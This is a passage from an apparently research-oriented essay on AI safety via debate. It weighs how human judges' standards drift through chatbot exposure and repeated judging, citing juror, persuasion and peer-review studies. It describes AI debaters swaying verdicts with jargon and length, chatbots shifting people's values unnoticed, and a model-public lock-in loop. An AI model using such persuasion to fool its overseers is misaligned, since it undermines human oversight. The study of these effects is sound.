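On the 100-point scale for how readily a judge dismisses anything without a price, let B be the original standard, which is the average score people would have had without AI-generated arguments. S is the shift that everyday exposure causes across society, and P is the further drift from judging debates. A newcomer scores B + S and an experienced judge scores B + S + P. The difference is P alone, because both scores include S.

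| Situation | Newcomers | Experienced judges | Gap | Experienced judges' total shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B = 50, S = 0, P = 3 | 50 | 53 | 3 | 3 |
| B = 50, S = 8, P = 3 | 58 | 61 | 3 | 11 |
| B = 50, S = 11, P = 0 | 61 | 61 | 0 | 11 |

When S is 8, the gap shows only 3 of the 11 points by which experienced judges have moved. Suppose S later reaches 11 and judging adds no further shift, perhaps because such arguments can't move people any further. The gap then falls from 3 to 0, and organisers might well conclude that they have eliminated drift, even though the total shift is still 11 points.

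The gap correctly measures what judging adds, but the AI systems learn from the judges' whole standard, including the part that came from outside. Measuring that part requires B or a substitute for it.

Rotation has the same limit as the comparison because shorter terms reduce P but not S. If S is 8 points and the effects add up, S raises the average shift under gradual drift from 3 points to 11 with six-month terms, and from 36 to 44 in a permanent pool after three years. Rotation still prevents 33 points of drift, but even the shortest terms can't bring the average shift below 8.

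Something similar happened in an American trial of prostate cancer screening, which randomly assigned more than 76,000 men to regular screening or usual care. It found no significant difference in deaths from the disease. But *Is it time for Canada to revisit its approach to prostate cancer* (Nguyen, Lofters and colleagues, 2025) reports that up to 90% of the men in the comparison group had also taken the screening blood test at least once. Later modelling, which combined this trial with a European one and allowed for their differences, suggested that screening lowers the death rate by about 30%. Those researchers knew that the exposure was a blood test and could estimate how many men had taken it. Debate organisers would find it much harder to say which of a recruit's conversations counted as exposure.

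Recruits may not notice the shift either. Ecologists call people's tendency to accept a degraded environment as normal "shifting baseline syndrome". Soga and Gaston (2024), in *Global synthesis indicates widespread occurrence of shifting baseline syndrome*, reviewed 73 case studies and found that younger people tend to have lower expectations of nature. Someone who forms her views while using chatbots likewise has no earlier standard to remember, so for her B is only a guess at how she would otherwise have turned out.

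### How debate training could feed back into the pool

S could also grow because of the debates themselves. Suppose debaters win by putting a price on everything, and the company releases the model trained in those debates. People who ask it about flood walls get answers that weigh costs and little else. Some of these people sign up as judges the following year, find arguments based on prices familiar and convincing, and reward them again, so the next model relies on prices even more.

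The loop starts with debate rewarding whatever persuades, and there is some evidence that it does. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026), 369 people each judged one AI-written debate about a detective story. Rewriting one side's speeches with devices such as jargon or extra length moved verdicts towards that side by an average of 8.6 percentage points. The researchers kept only rewrites that had swayed at least one AI judge, so a typical rewrite may have a smaller effect.

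The loop's total effect depends on how much of each shift feeds into the next. If the first release moves the public 4 points and each later release adds half as much as the one before, the total approaches 8 points. If every release adds another 4, the total keeps growing.

Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, found a similar threshold in a mathematical model. One AI system and N − 1 people try to estimate an unknown quantity. The AI learns from the people's beliefs with strength λ₁, and they trust its answer with strength λ₂. Each person treats that answer as independent evidence, even though it partly repeats what she told the AI, so she counts her own belief twice. If (N − 1)λ₁λ₂ is at most 1, everyone still converges on the truth. Above 1, they don't, and in simulations they became confident in a false answer. With 100 people, the product exceeds 1 if both strengths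 are slightly above 0.1. Qiu and colleagues add that fact-checking and knowledge the AI gets from elsewhere counteract this effect, and that people may trust a source less when it combines more people's beliefs.

They also looked for the loop in logs of real conversations with GPT models. The variety of ideas in users' messages fell suddenly after new versions came out, and stayed lower. But in some cases variety also rose over time, and a new version might change what people use a chatbot for without changing what they believe.

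Qiu and colleagues argue that developers make the same double-counting mistake when they treat people's preferences as independent of the model they are training. Debate verdicts from recruits who already use the model would have this problem too. The safety argument by Buhl and colleagues relies on continued training after release to keep the error rate down, so its later judges would come from a public already exposed to the model.

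However, this loop has still only been projected for value questions. Kenton and colleagues trained their debaters on mathematics and left tasks that can't be checked automatically to future work.

### Four kinds of exposure

Judges can be exposed in several ways, some easier for organisers to detect than others. The simplest is exposure to *particular arguments*. For example, a recruit may already have read that moving the residents of the flood-prone area would cost less than building a wall. Organisers could screen for this by asking which of several arguments she recognises, or avoid it by writing new questions.

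Researchers who run online studies have a similar concern about people who take part in many of them. *Tapped out or barely tapped?* reports that experienced workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk platform do better on a test of reflective thinking than less experienced participants elsewhere. However, few studies have shown that earlier exposure changes how workers on the platform behave. An argument's effect may also be limited to its topic. When Carro and colleagues asked a related question after a debate, instead of the one debated, the share of correct answers rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, but the difference was not statistically significant.

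A recruit may instead be used to *AI style*, the fluent and orderly way in which chatbots tend to argue. Organisers could partly screen for this by giving her the same argument in a chatbot's wording and in plainer wording, and checking whether she finds one more convincing. The test would not show whether a preference for the chatbot's wording came from using chatbots, since fluent speakers impressed people long before chatbots existed.

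*Shifted values* are much harder to screen for, because nobody recorded what the judge valued before and she may not know that anything changed. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (Rahman, Sadek and Desai, 2026) measured people's values before and after a short chat with an AI system. People's ratings of the chatbot did not predict whose values changed. The paper also cites an experiment with a deliberately biased AI writing assistant, in which most participants did not notice its influence. Organisers could reject every applicant who dismisses unpriced considerations, but they would then be choosing judges for their opinions, and the verdicts would increasingly reflect the organisers' own values.

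The last kind is *AI help while judging*. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) warns of feedback loops when people who label training data hand the work to AI models. A debate judge might similarly paste both sides into a chatbot and ask who won. Screening applicants would not prevent this, because it happens after they are hired, but having them judge in a supervised room without phones would. If 200 unsupervised judges all follow the same chatbot's advice, replacing them every six months hardly changes the standard the debaters face.

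### Whether different AI systems cancel out

S would stay small if different chatbots pushed people in different directions, and *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (Lyu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) showed that they can. In the study, 124 people discussed 20 dilemmas with either a model built to reason from moral rules or one built to reason from consequences. Each group moved towards its model's principle, but neither became less attached to the other principle. A population split between the two models would therefore become more inclined towards both principles, and the effects would not cancel out.

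Those models were built to disagree, but commercial models may not. Rahman, Sadek and Desai had 150 people talk through a dilemma with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, while another 50 read a fixed AI-written text. The researchers told the chatbots not to recommend anything or promote any values. All three still moved people towards personal interests and away from social ones by similar amounts.

Studies of the models' own political answers are more mixed. Barmettler (2026), in *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, gave 66 models a Swiss election questionnaire, and their answers clustered in one narrow region whatever country the models came from. The leading models agreed with one another more than politicians from the same party did. On 48 real referendums, though, models matched the popular result from 60% to 98% of the time, and xAI's Grok voted yes only three times. *Measuring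 Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) found that all nine models leaned the same way on only 8 of 24 issues. The Chinese model DeepSeek consistently supported the Chinese government, which most of the others opposed.

Researchers also disagree about how alike models are on open-ended questions. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) reported very similar answers across more than 70 models. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) replied in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that much of the similarity comes from answering the same prompt. They still found some similarity after accounting for this, and they left open whether the wider claim is true.

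For this objection to succeed, the systems would have to disagree about the standard that debate rewards. Left-wing and right-wing chatbots might both teach people to ignore whatever has no price. The systems' opposing effects would also have to cancel out after weighting each system by how many people use it. If 80% of people use a chatbot that moves them up 10 points and 20% use one that moves them down 10, the average still rises by 6 points.

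Even a perfect balance would leave half the pool at 60 and half at 40. The average would equal B, so comparisons between large groups would still be valid. But every recruit would have been exposed, and the outcome of a debate with one judge could depend on which chatbot she uses at home. The balance might also disappear if competing companies all trained their systems on verdicts from the same public.

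### Whether everyday exposure is too light to matter

Asking a chatbot for help with a letter is very different from hearing 120 debates. The shift that Rahman, Sadek and Desai measured had largely faded by the next task in the same session. If everyday influence always wears off that fast, organisers could get something close to an unexposed judge by keeping someone away from chatbots for a few hours. *Risks from AI persuasion* also argues that short interactions probably don't change people much, since only about 5% of Americans switched party leaning between 2011 and 2017. It predicts larger effects from AI companions and assistants that people talk to for months, which might influence their opinions as much as a partner does.

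Some effects of brief contact do last. Participants in Lyu and colleagues' experiment exchanged an average of about 49 messages with their model, and their moral inclinations were still different two weeks later. Rahman, Sadek and Desai describe another study in which five-minute chats with a chatbot instructed to change people's moral judgments also had effects that lasted two weeks, while neutral chats had none. Whether the chatbot is arguing for something may therefore matter more than how long the conversation lasts. A released model that treats price as the only consideration would fall somewhere between the persuasive and neutral chatbots, since nobody instructed it to persuade anyone.

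Everyday exposure can also be harmful despite being lighter, because there is so much more of it. Suppose one debate moves a judge 0.05 points, as before, and an ordinary conversation moves her a tenth as much. Two conversations a day for three years would move her about 11 points, compared with 6 for the 120 debates of a six-month term.

Everyday conversations might even have more influence per minute than debates. A chatbot user takes part in the conversation and usually hears from one adviser, while a debate judge mostly reads, and an opponent challenges what she reads. In the study by Rahman, Sadek and Desai, people who only read AI-written text moved about a third as far as those who chatted, and in a different direction. But the chats took longer, which might explain part of the difference.

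The objection succeeds if the effects of everyday use fade too quickly to build up, even over years, while the effects of judging last. S would then stay near zero, and the gap between new and experienced judges would show nearly all the drift. Rahman, Sadek and Desai followed people for a single session and Lyu and colleagues for three weeks, so neither study can show what years of daily use do.

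## Does exposure build up in the same judge?

A term limit works only if small influences add up, so the question matters even more inside a debate programme. Nobody has followed debate judges long enough to know whether this happens. The nearest evidence comes from jurors who sat on several trials and from people who talked to persuasive chatbots.

### Jurors who serve more than once

Trials in Fayette County, Kentucky, give some support to the belief that repeat jurors convict more readily. The circuit court there held 175 criminal trials in 1973, mostly for felonies, and jurors were on call for a month and could sit more than once. Juries with a greater number of experienced members were more likely to convict, as were juries whose members had more experience in total. The correlation was statistically significant but modest.

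Himelein, Nietzel and Dillehay (1991), in *Effects of Prior Juror Experience on Jury Sentencing*, studied punishment instead. They examined 143 criminal trials over two years in a state circuit court, where jurors served 30-day terms and chose the sentence within guidelines from the judge. 101 people rated the severity of the sentences from 1 to 100, and by these ratings the more experienced juries were significantly harsher. Himelein and colleagues speculate that jurors grow sceptical of defendants after repeated contact with the same judges and prosecutors. But their measure of experience also included civil trials, which have no prosecutor.

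In *The Effect of Jury Experience on Jury Verdicts*, Chastain found no significant link between jury experience and verdicts in 88 verdicts from one Arkansas district in 1978 and 1979. He scored each jury by adding up how many times its twelve members had served, including the current trial, so a jury of complete beginners scored 12. Juries with low scores convicted in 34 of 44 trials (77%), and juries that scored 30 or more convicted in 13 of 15 (87%). The gap is in the same direction as the one in Kentucky, but with only 15 highly experienced juries, the true difference could plausibly range from 12 points fewer convictions to about 30 points more. Chastain concluded that experience and verdicts are unrelated, but his data are too limited to establish that. His sentencing results are in the opposite direction to those of Himelein and colleagues, but they are not significant either.

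Even a strong link between experience and conviction would not show that serving had changed jurors, partly because the order of cases can affect conviction rates. If a court heard its strongest cases last, experienced juries would convict more often even if nobody's standards had changed. Hearing the strongest cases first could hide a real hardening among experienced jurors, because beginners would also convict often. A former prosecutor told Chastain that his office tried to open each court session with cases it was very unlikely to lose, because it thought new jurors were more open to defence arguments.

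Experienced jurors may also differ from other jurors before they serve. In Fayette County, people who convicted in their first trial did not serve more often afterwards, so the courts were apparently not retaining jurors who favoured the prosecution. But people whose first jury failed to agree did serve less often afterwards. If some of them were stubborn holdouts, the remaining experienced jurors would find it easier to reach a unanimous conviction, even if serving had changed none of them.

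Finally, jurors pick up information. Chastain suggests that an experienced Arkansas juror would probably guess that a defendant who stays silent has a felony record, and would be more likely to know that prisoners usually served little more than a sixth of their sentences. One such juror could tell the other eleven and change the verdict without changing anyone's values. A debate judge who has learned to distrust partial quotations might likewise decide differently without having drifted.

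To separate these explanations, a court would need the same people to judge the same case before and after a month of service, alongside others who had not served. We also can't tell from the jury records how any change accumulates. Even if jurors became more likely to convict after their first trial and never changed again, juries with more total experience would still convict more often, because they tend to contain fewer beginners.

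### What one debate leaves behind

A judge's standards can drift only if a debate on one question affects how she judges others. Carro and colleagues came closest to testing this when they had some participants read a debate and then answer a related question. For example, the debate might be about whether American policy in the 1970s restricted an existing market for supersonic aircraft or merely supported exploratory research, and the later question might be whether an accident in 2000 involved a commercial flight or a test flight. Someone who had learned from the debate that supersonic airliners existed had a good chance of answering the later question correctly.

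Before the debate, 50.6% of these participants were right about the question to be debated. Afterwards, 58.4% were right about the related one. The 95% confidence interval for the second figure runs from 49% to 67%, so the result is compatible with guessing. It is also compatible with complete transfer, since 57.6% of people who answered the question they had just seen debated were right. Any transfer would have been of a fact about aircraft, not a standard for weighing arguments. The experiment also could not measure whether exposure builds up, since each person judged only one debate.

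Each of the 68 judges in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* judged several debates. Half held mainstream views about COVID-19 and half were sceptical. Mainstream judges reversed their true-or-false answer after 24% of debates, and sceptical judges after 28%. With a single AI adviser, which argued for the wrong answer about half the time, mainstream judges reversed their answer 38% of the time and sceptical judges 35%. Mainstream judges abandoned a correct answer in 8.6% of debates and 22.9% of sessions with one adviser.

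An opponent therefore seems to limit how far a judge moves on the disputed point, so experiments with one persuasive chatbot probably show larger shifts than a debate would produce. But an opponent does not protect the judge from assumptions that both debaters share, such as the assumption that only price matters.

These judges completed an average of 15 sessions across both kinds, at about 11 minutes each. That is nearly three hours of AI arguments per person, enough to check whether the last debates moved people less than the first. The study's statistical models adjust for differences between judges but not for how many sessions each judge had already completed. The researchers released their data, so someone else could add that adjustment.

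### How long a shift lasts

If the effect of each debate wears off before the next few arrive, little can build up. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues measured how long such effects last for political opinions in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, which reports experiments with almost 77,000 British adults. A chatbot argued for a position on one issue in conversations averaging nine minutes. Talking to OpenAI's GPT-4o moved people's agreement by about 9 points on a 100-point scale, while reading a 200-word message from the same model moved it by 6.1. After a month, 36% to 42% of the conversation's effect remained, or roughly 3 to 4 points.

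Most of the remaining effect also fades eventually. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, invited everyone who had taken part in similar conversations to a follow-up survey, and 2,782 people rated their opinions again five to ten months after their conversation. The AI systems' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, or 14% of its original size. The effect of human persuaders, including champion debaters, had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4 and was no longer detectable. In a separate experiment on charitable giving, neither the AI nor professional fundraisers had a detectable effect on a new donation about four and a half months later.

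Moral judgments may be slower to recover. Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, asked 53 people to rate the immorality of acts such as a manager promoting an underperforming relative. A chatbot then argued for leniency on acts they had rated above the middle of the nine-point scale and for strictness on acts they had rated below it. Among the 47 people who returned two weeks later, ratings of the acts it had defended fell from 7.48 before the conversation to 6.98 just after it and 6.81 at the return visit. Ratings of acts that people had discussed with a neutral chatbot did not change significantly.

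Teng and colleagues describe the effect as growing over the two weeks, but the second drop was too small to distinguish from chance. The chatbot always argued towards the middle of the scale, where extreme ratings tend to move anyway when people rate something twice, but the researchers report further checks that ruled this out as the explanation. The effect on how severely people wanted to punish the same acts was weak and inconsistent. A judge could change her mind about one manager without adopting a new standard for the next case.

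### Experiments that repeat the exposure

A few recent experiments brought people back for further sessions. In *Divergent Paths to Depolarization*, Zhu, Naqvi and colleagues (2026) had Americans argue with a chatbot about a political issue and then, 14 days later, about a different one. They measured people's general tendency to see things from others' point of view, which is closer to a judge's standards than an opinion on one issue is. Among people who defended their own position, this tendency rose slightly in the first session and did not rise further in the second. Among those who argued against their own position, it changed only between the sessions. Neither group's overall change was significant, and Zhu and colleagues treat these results as exploratory. The results are consistent with an effect that levels off early, but two sessions are too few to establish one.

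Rani, Danry and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*, followed 67 people over four weeks. In sessions at weeks 0, 2 and 4, participants judged alone whether some news items were real, discussed those items with a chatbot that argued for the right answer, and then judged new items alone. Their accuracy on the new items was 15.3 percentage points lower in week 4 than in week 0.

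That decline may not be lasting damage, because accuracy at the start of the sessions, before the chatbot appeared, fell by only 6.8 points, which was not statistically significant. If people had permanently lost the skill, they should have done just as badly at that stage. Rani and colleagues suggest that much of the decline came from fatigue or short-term dependence on the AI, with some recovery between sessions. Everyone in the study used the chatbot, so it is also unclear how people would have changed over a month of taking the same kind of test without it.

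The timing of a test therefore matters, because a judge who seems to have drifted at the end of a long day may be back to normal the next morning. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) raises the same concern. It found that people who had just shared their feelings with an AI were more likely to choose an AI over a person next time. Participants made that choice immediately afterwards, so the study could not distinguish a lasting preference from the immediate effect of sharing.

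Repeated exposure may change people's attitudes to an AI more easily than it leads them to adopt the AI's opinions. In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people discussed relationship advice with a chatbot for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. Their ratings of how competent and useful the chatbot was, and how close they felt to it, depended more on repeated contact than on whether it knew anything about them. Here too, every group used a chatbot, so some of the change could come from answering the same questions five days in a row. If debate judges respond in the same way, they might come to trust the debaters long before they share the debaters' values. A judge who trusts the debaters may ask for fewer quotations, which would make her easier to fool even if her standards hadn't changed.

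*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) reports a three-week experiment with 1,400 adults. One group did not use AI, and the others had 12 conversations with a chatbot that was flattering, challenging or neutral. The effect described in the title is on people's lives outside those conversations, which is some evidence that repeated contact can change more than an opinion on the topic discussed. The group without AI answered surveys only at the start and end, so comparisons with it can show the total change but not whether it came early or late. The experiment is also comparable only to the start of a six-month term, because a judge who hears 20 debates a month would pass her twelfth in under three weeks.

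*Talk2AI* (Carrillo, Taietta and colleagues, 2026) provides data that could help with the timing. In the study, 770 Italian adults discussed one topic with the same AI model in four weekly sessions and reported after each session how much it had changed their views. Researchers could use these reports to check whether the fourth conversation influenced people as much as the first. They would have to allow for dropouts, since 2,644 people had registered, and for the possibility that people misjudged how much their views had changed.

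### Which term length each pattern would justify

These results fit fading better than steady accumulation. Political opinions lost most of their shift within months, and accuracy in spotting fake news partly recovered within two weeks. But some of the political effect lasted, and the effect on moral judgments showed no sign of fading after two weeks. The best guess is that most of a debate's influence disappears and a small part stays. This is only a guess because most of the evidence concerns opinions on particular issues, while drift is a change in the standards a judge applies across issues.

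Rotation would prevent a much smaller shift if the effect of each debate fades, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose, as before, that each debate moves a judge 0.05 points and she hears 20 a month. If 40% of that effect remains after one month and 14% remains permanently, the average shift in a permanent pool after three years is about 6 points, compared with 36 without fading. With six-month terms it is about 1 point, compared with 3. The 40% and the 14% come from separate experiments on political persuasion, so the result is an illustration and not a forecast.

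| How the effect of debates behaves | Average shift, permanent pool after three years | Average shift, six-month terms | Term it would justify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Builds up steadily and never fades | 36 | 3 | Six months, or shorter if recruits are plentiful |
| Levels off after ten debates and never fades | 36 | 34 | Fewer than ten debates; longer limits barely help |
| Loses 60% every month until nothing is left | 1 | 1 | No limit |
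| Fades, but 14% stays permanently | 6 | 1 | About two years |

The two-year term in the last row is how long the shift would take to grow to roughly what six-month terms would allow if nothing faded. With two-year terms, the average shift would be about 2.4 points, and a pool of 200 would need 100 recruits a year instead of 400. Judges would also have four times as long to use whatever skills they had learned.

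If most of the effect fades, organisers could give judges a break instead of replacing them. In the same calculation, 70% of the temporary part disappears in one month and 91% in two, so a judge could take two months off and return with little more than the permanent part. Courts already have similar rules for other reasons. In the Arkansas district that Chastain studied, jurors who had completed their service could not serve again for two years. A break would not reduce an effect that levels off early and stays, and the judge would still encounter AI arguments in everyday life during it.

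Repetition is the main reason to doubt that the fading pattern applies to debate judges. People in the persuasion experiments heard the case for a position and could then encounter the other side or forget what they heard. A debate judge may meet the same assumption about prices again the next day. Rani and colleagues cite psychological research showing that repeated claims seem more accurate, even to people who know the subject well. If repetition has the same effect on a judge's standards, a larger share of the influence would last after the fiftieth debate than after the first, and drift would look more like steady accumulation. In their 2026 paper, Hackenburg and colleagues leave it to future work to test whether repeated conversations sustain or compound the effects they measured.

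Until someone has tested this, six-month terms are a safer choice than two-year terms. If drift is steady, the average shift would reach 12 points with two-year terms and 3 with six-month terms. If drift fades, six-month terms would mean recruiting more often than necessary and losing judges who could have stayed.

A programme could test whether the effects of exposure fade during a break without recruiting more judges. After six months, it could randomly assign half of a group of judges to take two months off while the others carried on, then show both halves the same new debates. It would also need verdicts on comparable debates from before the break. If the rested judges had moved back towards the verdicts they gave in their first week, breaks could replace some dismissals, provided the change did not come from lost skill. Including some questions with known answers would help to check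 this, because lost skill should also lower the judges' accuracy on those questions.

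## Does judging improve with experience?

If judges learn nothing from the work, they have no skill to lose during a break, and a programme that replaces them early loses little except the cost of recruiting replacements. The longest records of people doing similar work come from peer review, in which scientists assess manuscripts for journals.

### Fourteen years of peer reviews

Editors at *Annals of Emergency Medicine* rate every review they receive from 1 to 5. In 2011 the journal's editor-in-chief, Michael Callaham, and the biostatistician Charles McCulloch published an analysis of 14,808 reviews by 1,499 people over 14 years. Davis (2011), in *That Certain Age*, reports that reviewers' scores fell by about 0.04 points a year on average. Scores declined for 92% of reviewers, and even the best reviewers lost about 0.03 points a year.

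This decline is slow. Someone who started at 4.0 and declined at the average rate would still score 3.8 after five years. According to Retraction Watch's *do peer reviewers get worse with experience* (2010), a change matters to an editor once it reaches about half a point, and the average reviewer would have taken 12.5 years to lose that much. The result is compatible with Callaham's remark in *Training and Experience of Peer Reviewers* (2007) that good reviewers generally stay good for many years.

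The 92% figure probably makes the decline look more uniform than it was. Each person wrote only about ten reviews on average, too few to estimate an individual trend well, and statistical models of the type this journal uses pull such estimates towards the group average.

Whether the decline came from the passage of time or the number of reviews matters a great deal for debate. Callaham and Tercier (2007), in *The Relationship of Previous Training and Experience of Journal Peer Reviewers*, studied 306 of the same journal's reviewers, who averaged 9.4 reviews in four years. At that pace, a reviewer completes about 29 reviews in 12.5 years. A debate judge who hears 20 debates a month reaches 29 in six weeks, so if each debate lowers a judge's performance as much as each review lowered a reviewer's, even a six-month term is far too long. If the decline came from the passage of time, none of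 the terms proposed for debate judges would make a difference.

The journal's overall average did not fall, because newcomers started with higher scores than the people they replaced. Reisz (2010), in *Time and experience are no friends of peer review*, adds that the newcomers' scores then declined too. This is some of the best evidence from any setting for refreshing a pool of judges, since a steady intake seems to have kept the pool's average quality stable while most members slowly got worse.

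### Why the scores fell

Callaham and McCulloch suggested ageing as one cause, because mental abilities decline and training goes out of date. They also suggested that senior researchers have more demands on their time and lose interest in a familiar task. Callaham favoured this second explanation in a comment under Retraction Watch's article. He wrote that he still reviewed occasionally but was no longer willing to explain all his reasoning in detail, and that many manuscripts now seemed predictable to him.

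Boredom could affect a debate judge much sooner than ageing would. After 500 debates, she may recognise an argument from its opening sentence and skim the rest. A shorter term would help, but so might a break, a lighter caseload or better pay, without the need to replace her. Peer reviewers are mostly unpaid, so they may lose motivation more easily than people who judge debates for a living.

The editors' standards may also have risen. *Peer Review*, an overview of journal reviewing, lists "escalating expectations" among the proposed reasons for the decline. Callaham and McCulloch adjusted for some editors marking more harshly than others, but it is harder to rule out that the whole journal became stricter. If it did, each reviewer might have stayed as good as before while each year's newcomers were better than the last. Individual scores would then fall while the average stayed flat, the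 same pattern as if reviewers had got worse.

The scores also measure how useful a review is to editors and authors, which is different from whether the reviewer reached the right decision. A reader of Davis's article gave the example of a senior researcher who correctly rejects a bad paper in one line and gets a low mark. Debate training uses the judge's verdict, so shorter explanations matter little to the debaters if the verdicts stay accurate. A former editor of the *Journal of Endocrinology* told Reisz that newcomers sometimes gave more detailed comments while experienced reviewers concentrated on the bigger picture, and that he could not say which was better.

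### Choosing good reviewers and training them

Even if practice does little for any one person, experienced people might still judge better because of what they learned elsewhere. Callaham and Tercier tested this by asking reviewers about their academic rank, training in statistics, grants and other qualifications, then comparing the answers with ratings of 2,856 reviews. Almost none of these qualifications predicted better reviews. Given one acceptable and one unacceptable review, their full statistical model would correctly identify which was which about 52% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Reviewers within ten years of finishing their training did somewhat better than those who had finished earlier, before the researchers adjusted for other differences.

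The results are weak partly because the journal stops using people who regularly write poor reviews. Only 189 of the 2,856 reviews were unsatisfactory, so the study mostly compared competent reviewers with one another. Experience might distinguish good reviewers from bad ones more clearly in an unfiltered pool.

Testing candidates on the work itself seems more promising. For the 2020 International Conference on Machine Learning, Stelmakh, Shah and colleagues recruited students and recent graduates, most of whom lacked the publications or reviewing record that the conference normally required (*A Novice-Reviewer Experiment to Address Scarcity of Qualified Reviewers in Large Conferences*, 2020). Each candidate reviewed one unpublished paper. The organisers received 134 reviews, asked the papers' authors and other experts to assess them, and invited the 52 best reviewers to join the conference.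 Senior reviewers, who did not know which reviewers were novices, later rated the novices' reviews at 2.26 out of 3 on average, compared with 2.08 for the regular reviewers' reviews.

The novices had several advantages. They reviewed three papers each, while the regular reviewers averaged 5.4, and their papers matched their expertise more closely. They could also consult a senior researcher and received extra reminders. Their reviews were about two-thirds longer, which may have impressed the people rating them. Stelmakh and colleagues conclude that novices can usefully add to an experienced pool but cannot replace it. They also report that at another large conference that year, first-time reviewers wrote slightly better reviews than people who had reviewed before, possibly because people try harder the first time.

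For a debate programme, this suggests that a short trial can find capable beginners, though rotation would then require more applicants. Stelmakh and colleagues started with 200 volunteers to get 52 reviewers. At the same rate, replacing 400 judges a year would take more than 1,500 applicants. If judges served ten-debate terms, the programme would need 4,800 recruits, and so about 18,500 applicants.

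*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) used 21 human judges selected for how often they agreed with others and how well they explained their decisions. Their accuracy varied less from judge to judge when they heard a debate than when they heard a single AI adviser. If that holds more widely, replacing one well-chosen judge with another should affect a programme's accuracy fairly little.

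Training has a worse record than selection, at least in peer review. Houry, Green and Callaham (2012), in *Does mentoring new peer reviewers improve review quality?*, randomly assigned new reviewers at *Annals of Emergency Medicine* to review their first three manuscripts with or without a mentor. The mentors were among the journal's best reviewers and assessed the same papers as the newcomers. The 24 reviewers with mentors averaged 3.5 and the 22 without averaged 3.4, and scores tended to fall over time in both groups. The trial was small, so mentoring could have raised scores by as much as 0.6 points or lowered them by 0.4, but the results show no sign of a large benefit.

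Earlier attempts at the same journal also failed. Workshops were popular but changed nothing. Written feedback did not help most reviewers, and Callaham said it made the poor ones worse, according to *Peer review*, a Science News report from a 2009 conference. Another journal's self-teaching course helped people find slightly more errors, but the gain was gone six months later.

Houry and colleagues think that reviewers may need much more detailed feedback, while the manuscript is still fresh in their minds. Journals rarely provide this, and for most papers nobody can say whether the reviewer was right. Decades of peer review therefore show that practice without good feedback does not reliably help, but they don't show what practice with good feedback would do. Debates with known answers are a better place to learn, because organisers can tell the judge the answer immediately.

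### Experience and persuasive rhetoric

A study of AI debate found little sign that experience helps judges, although it did not test the effect of practice. In Liu and colleagues' detective-story experiment, devices such as jargon shifted verdicts by 8.6 percentage points. People who reported more experience of judging debates were no more accurate, and those who said they were familiar with the device in their debate were just as likely as others to side with the debater who used it. Among fans of detective stories, 42% chose the real culprit, compared with 58% of people who knew little about such stories, but a gap of that size could easily arise by chance among so many comparisons.

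Participants rated their own experience with structured arguments in general, not with AI debates. Each judged only one debate, apart from a short practice round. Someone who has judged school debates for years may never have learned which of her verdicts were wrong, so the result does not rule out that judging a hundred AI debates and learning the correct answers would improve her judgment.

Recognising the rhetoric seemed to help people resist it. The 88 participants who correctly identified which side had used a device chose that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for the others. Yet they were no better at finding the culprit (52% were right, compared with 51% of the others). The devices appeared equally often on the true side and the false side, so a judge who distrusted whoever used them would lose as many right answers as she gained. That suspicion would help if dishonest debaters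 used such devices more than honest ones did.

Even the drop from 63% to 48% may overstate how much recognition helps. Participants identified the biased side after giving their verdicts, so some may have called a side biased because they had already rejected it. They were also poor at detecting biased rhetoric. About 55% reported it in debates that contained one of the devices, compared with 49% in debates that did not.

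Speaking order affected judges' accuracy more than rhetoric did. Judges were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the real culprit spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. Organisers could deal with this without experienced judges by running each debate twice, with the sides in opposite order.

Some of what judges might learn from experience could also mislead them later. Participants who said they had relied mainly on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for everyone else. The gap was wider in a story about a stolen necklace, at 85% against 25%. But in one about a missing quarterback, people who relied on physical evidence did worse than the rest, at 63% against 76%. A judge who had learned to rely on physical evidence from cases like the necklace could therefore be misled in cases like the quarterback.

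### A case where reviewers improved

Human reviewers improved at Meta, where they work alongside an AI judge to check conversations between customers and companies' AI agents. In *Designing Reliable LLM-as-a-Judge Measurement Systems for Multi-Turn Business Agents*, Luo and Gao (2026) scored the reviewers by the share of failures they caught minus the share of sound conversations they wrongly flagged, so a reviewer with rates of 70% and 20% would score 0.5. Over four and a half months, the reviewers' scores rose by 0.11 to 0.16 on each of the four things that auditors checked, such as whether the agent had fully solved the customer's problem.

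The reviewers had far more feedback than journals give their reviewers. Each one labelled a conversation without seeing the AI judge's answer, and when the reviewer and the AI judge disagreed, a stronger reviewer made the final decision. Senior staff audited a sample of the results. The company also mixed conversations with known labels into the ordinary queue, so that reviewers could not tell when they were being tested.

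It is unclear how much of the improvement came from practice. During the same months, the company rewrote its guidelines, trained the reviewers and changed which samples it audited. Its regular tests of reviewers also led to more than 70 reassignments, so the average could have risen partly because better people were doing the work. The reviewers' scores then stayed flat for ten weeks, which suggests that they had learned most of what they could in this way within a few months.

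After that, the reviewers never disagreed with the auditors. Luo and Gao say that the reviewers' performance could no longer be measured, and don't treat the agreement as perfect accuracy. The same pattern would be more worrying on the flood question. Customer conversations contain facts that auditors can check. But judges who come to agree with their auditors about the worth of an old district may only have adopted the auditors' values, and an organiser could record that drift as improvement.

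Working harder without an answer key can also leave people more confident but no more accurate. In *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), people who researched an AI model's answers online became more confident in them, even when the answers were wrong. The study measured the effect of working longer on a single question, so it is only weak evidence about the effect of judging for a whole term without an answer key.

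### The best term if judges both learn and drift

A worked example with invented numbers shows how learning and drift trade off. Suppose a judge's chance of error at her *k*th debate, in per cent, is

30 + 10e^(−k/15) + 0.05k

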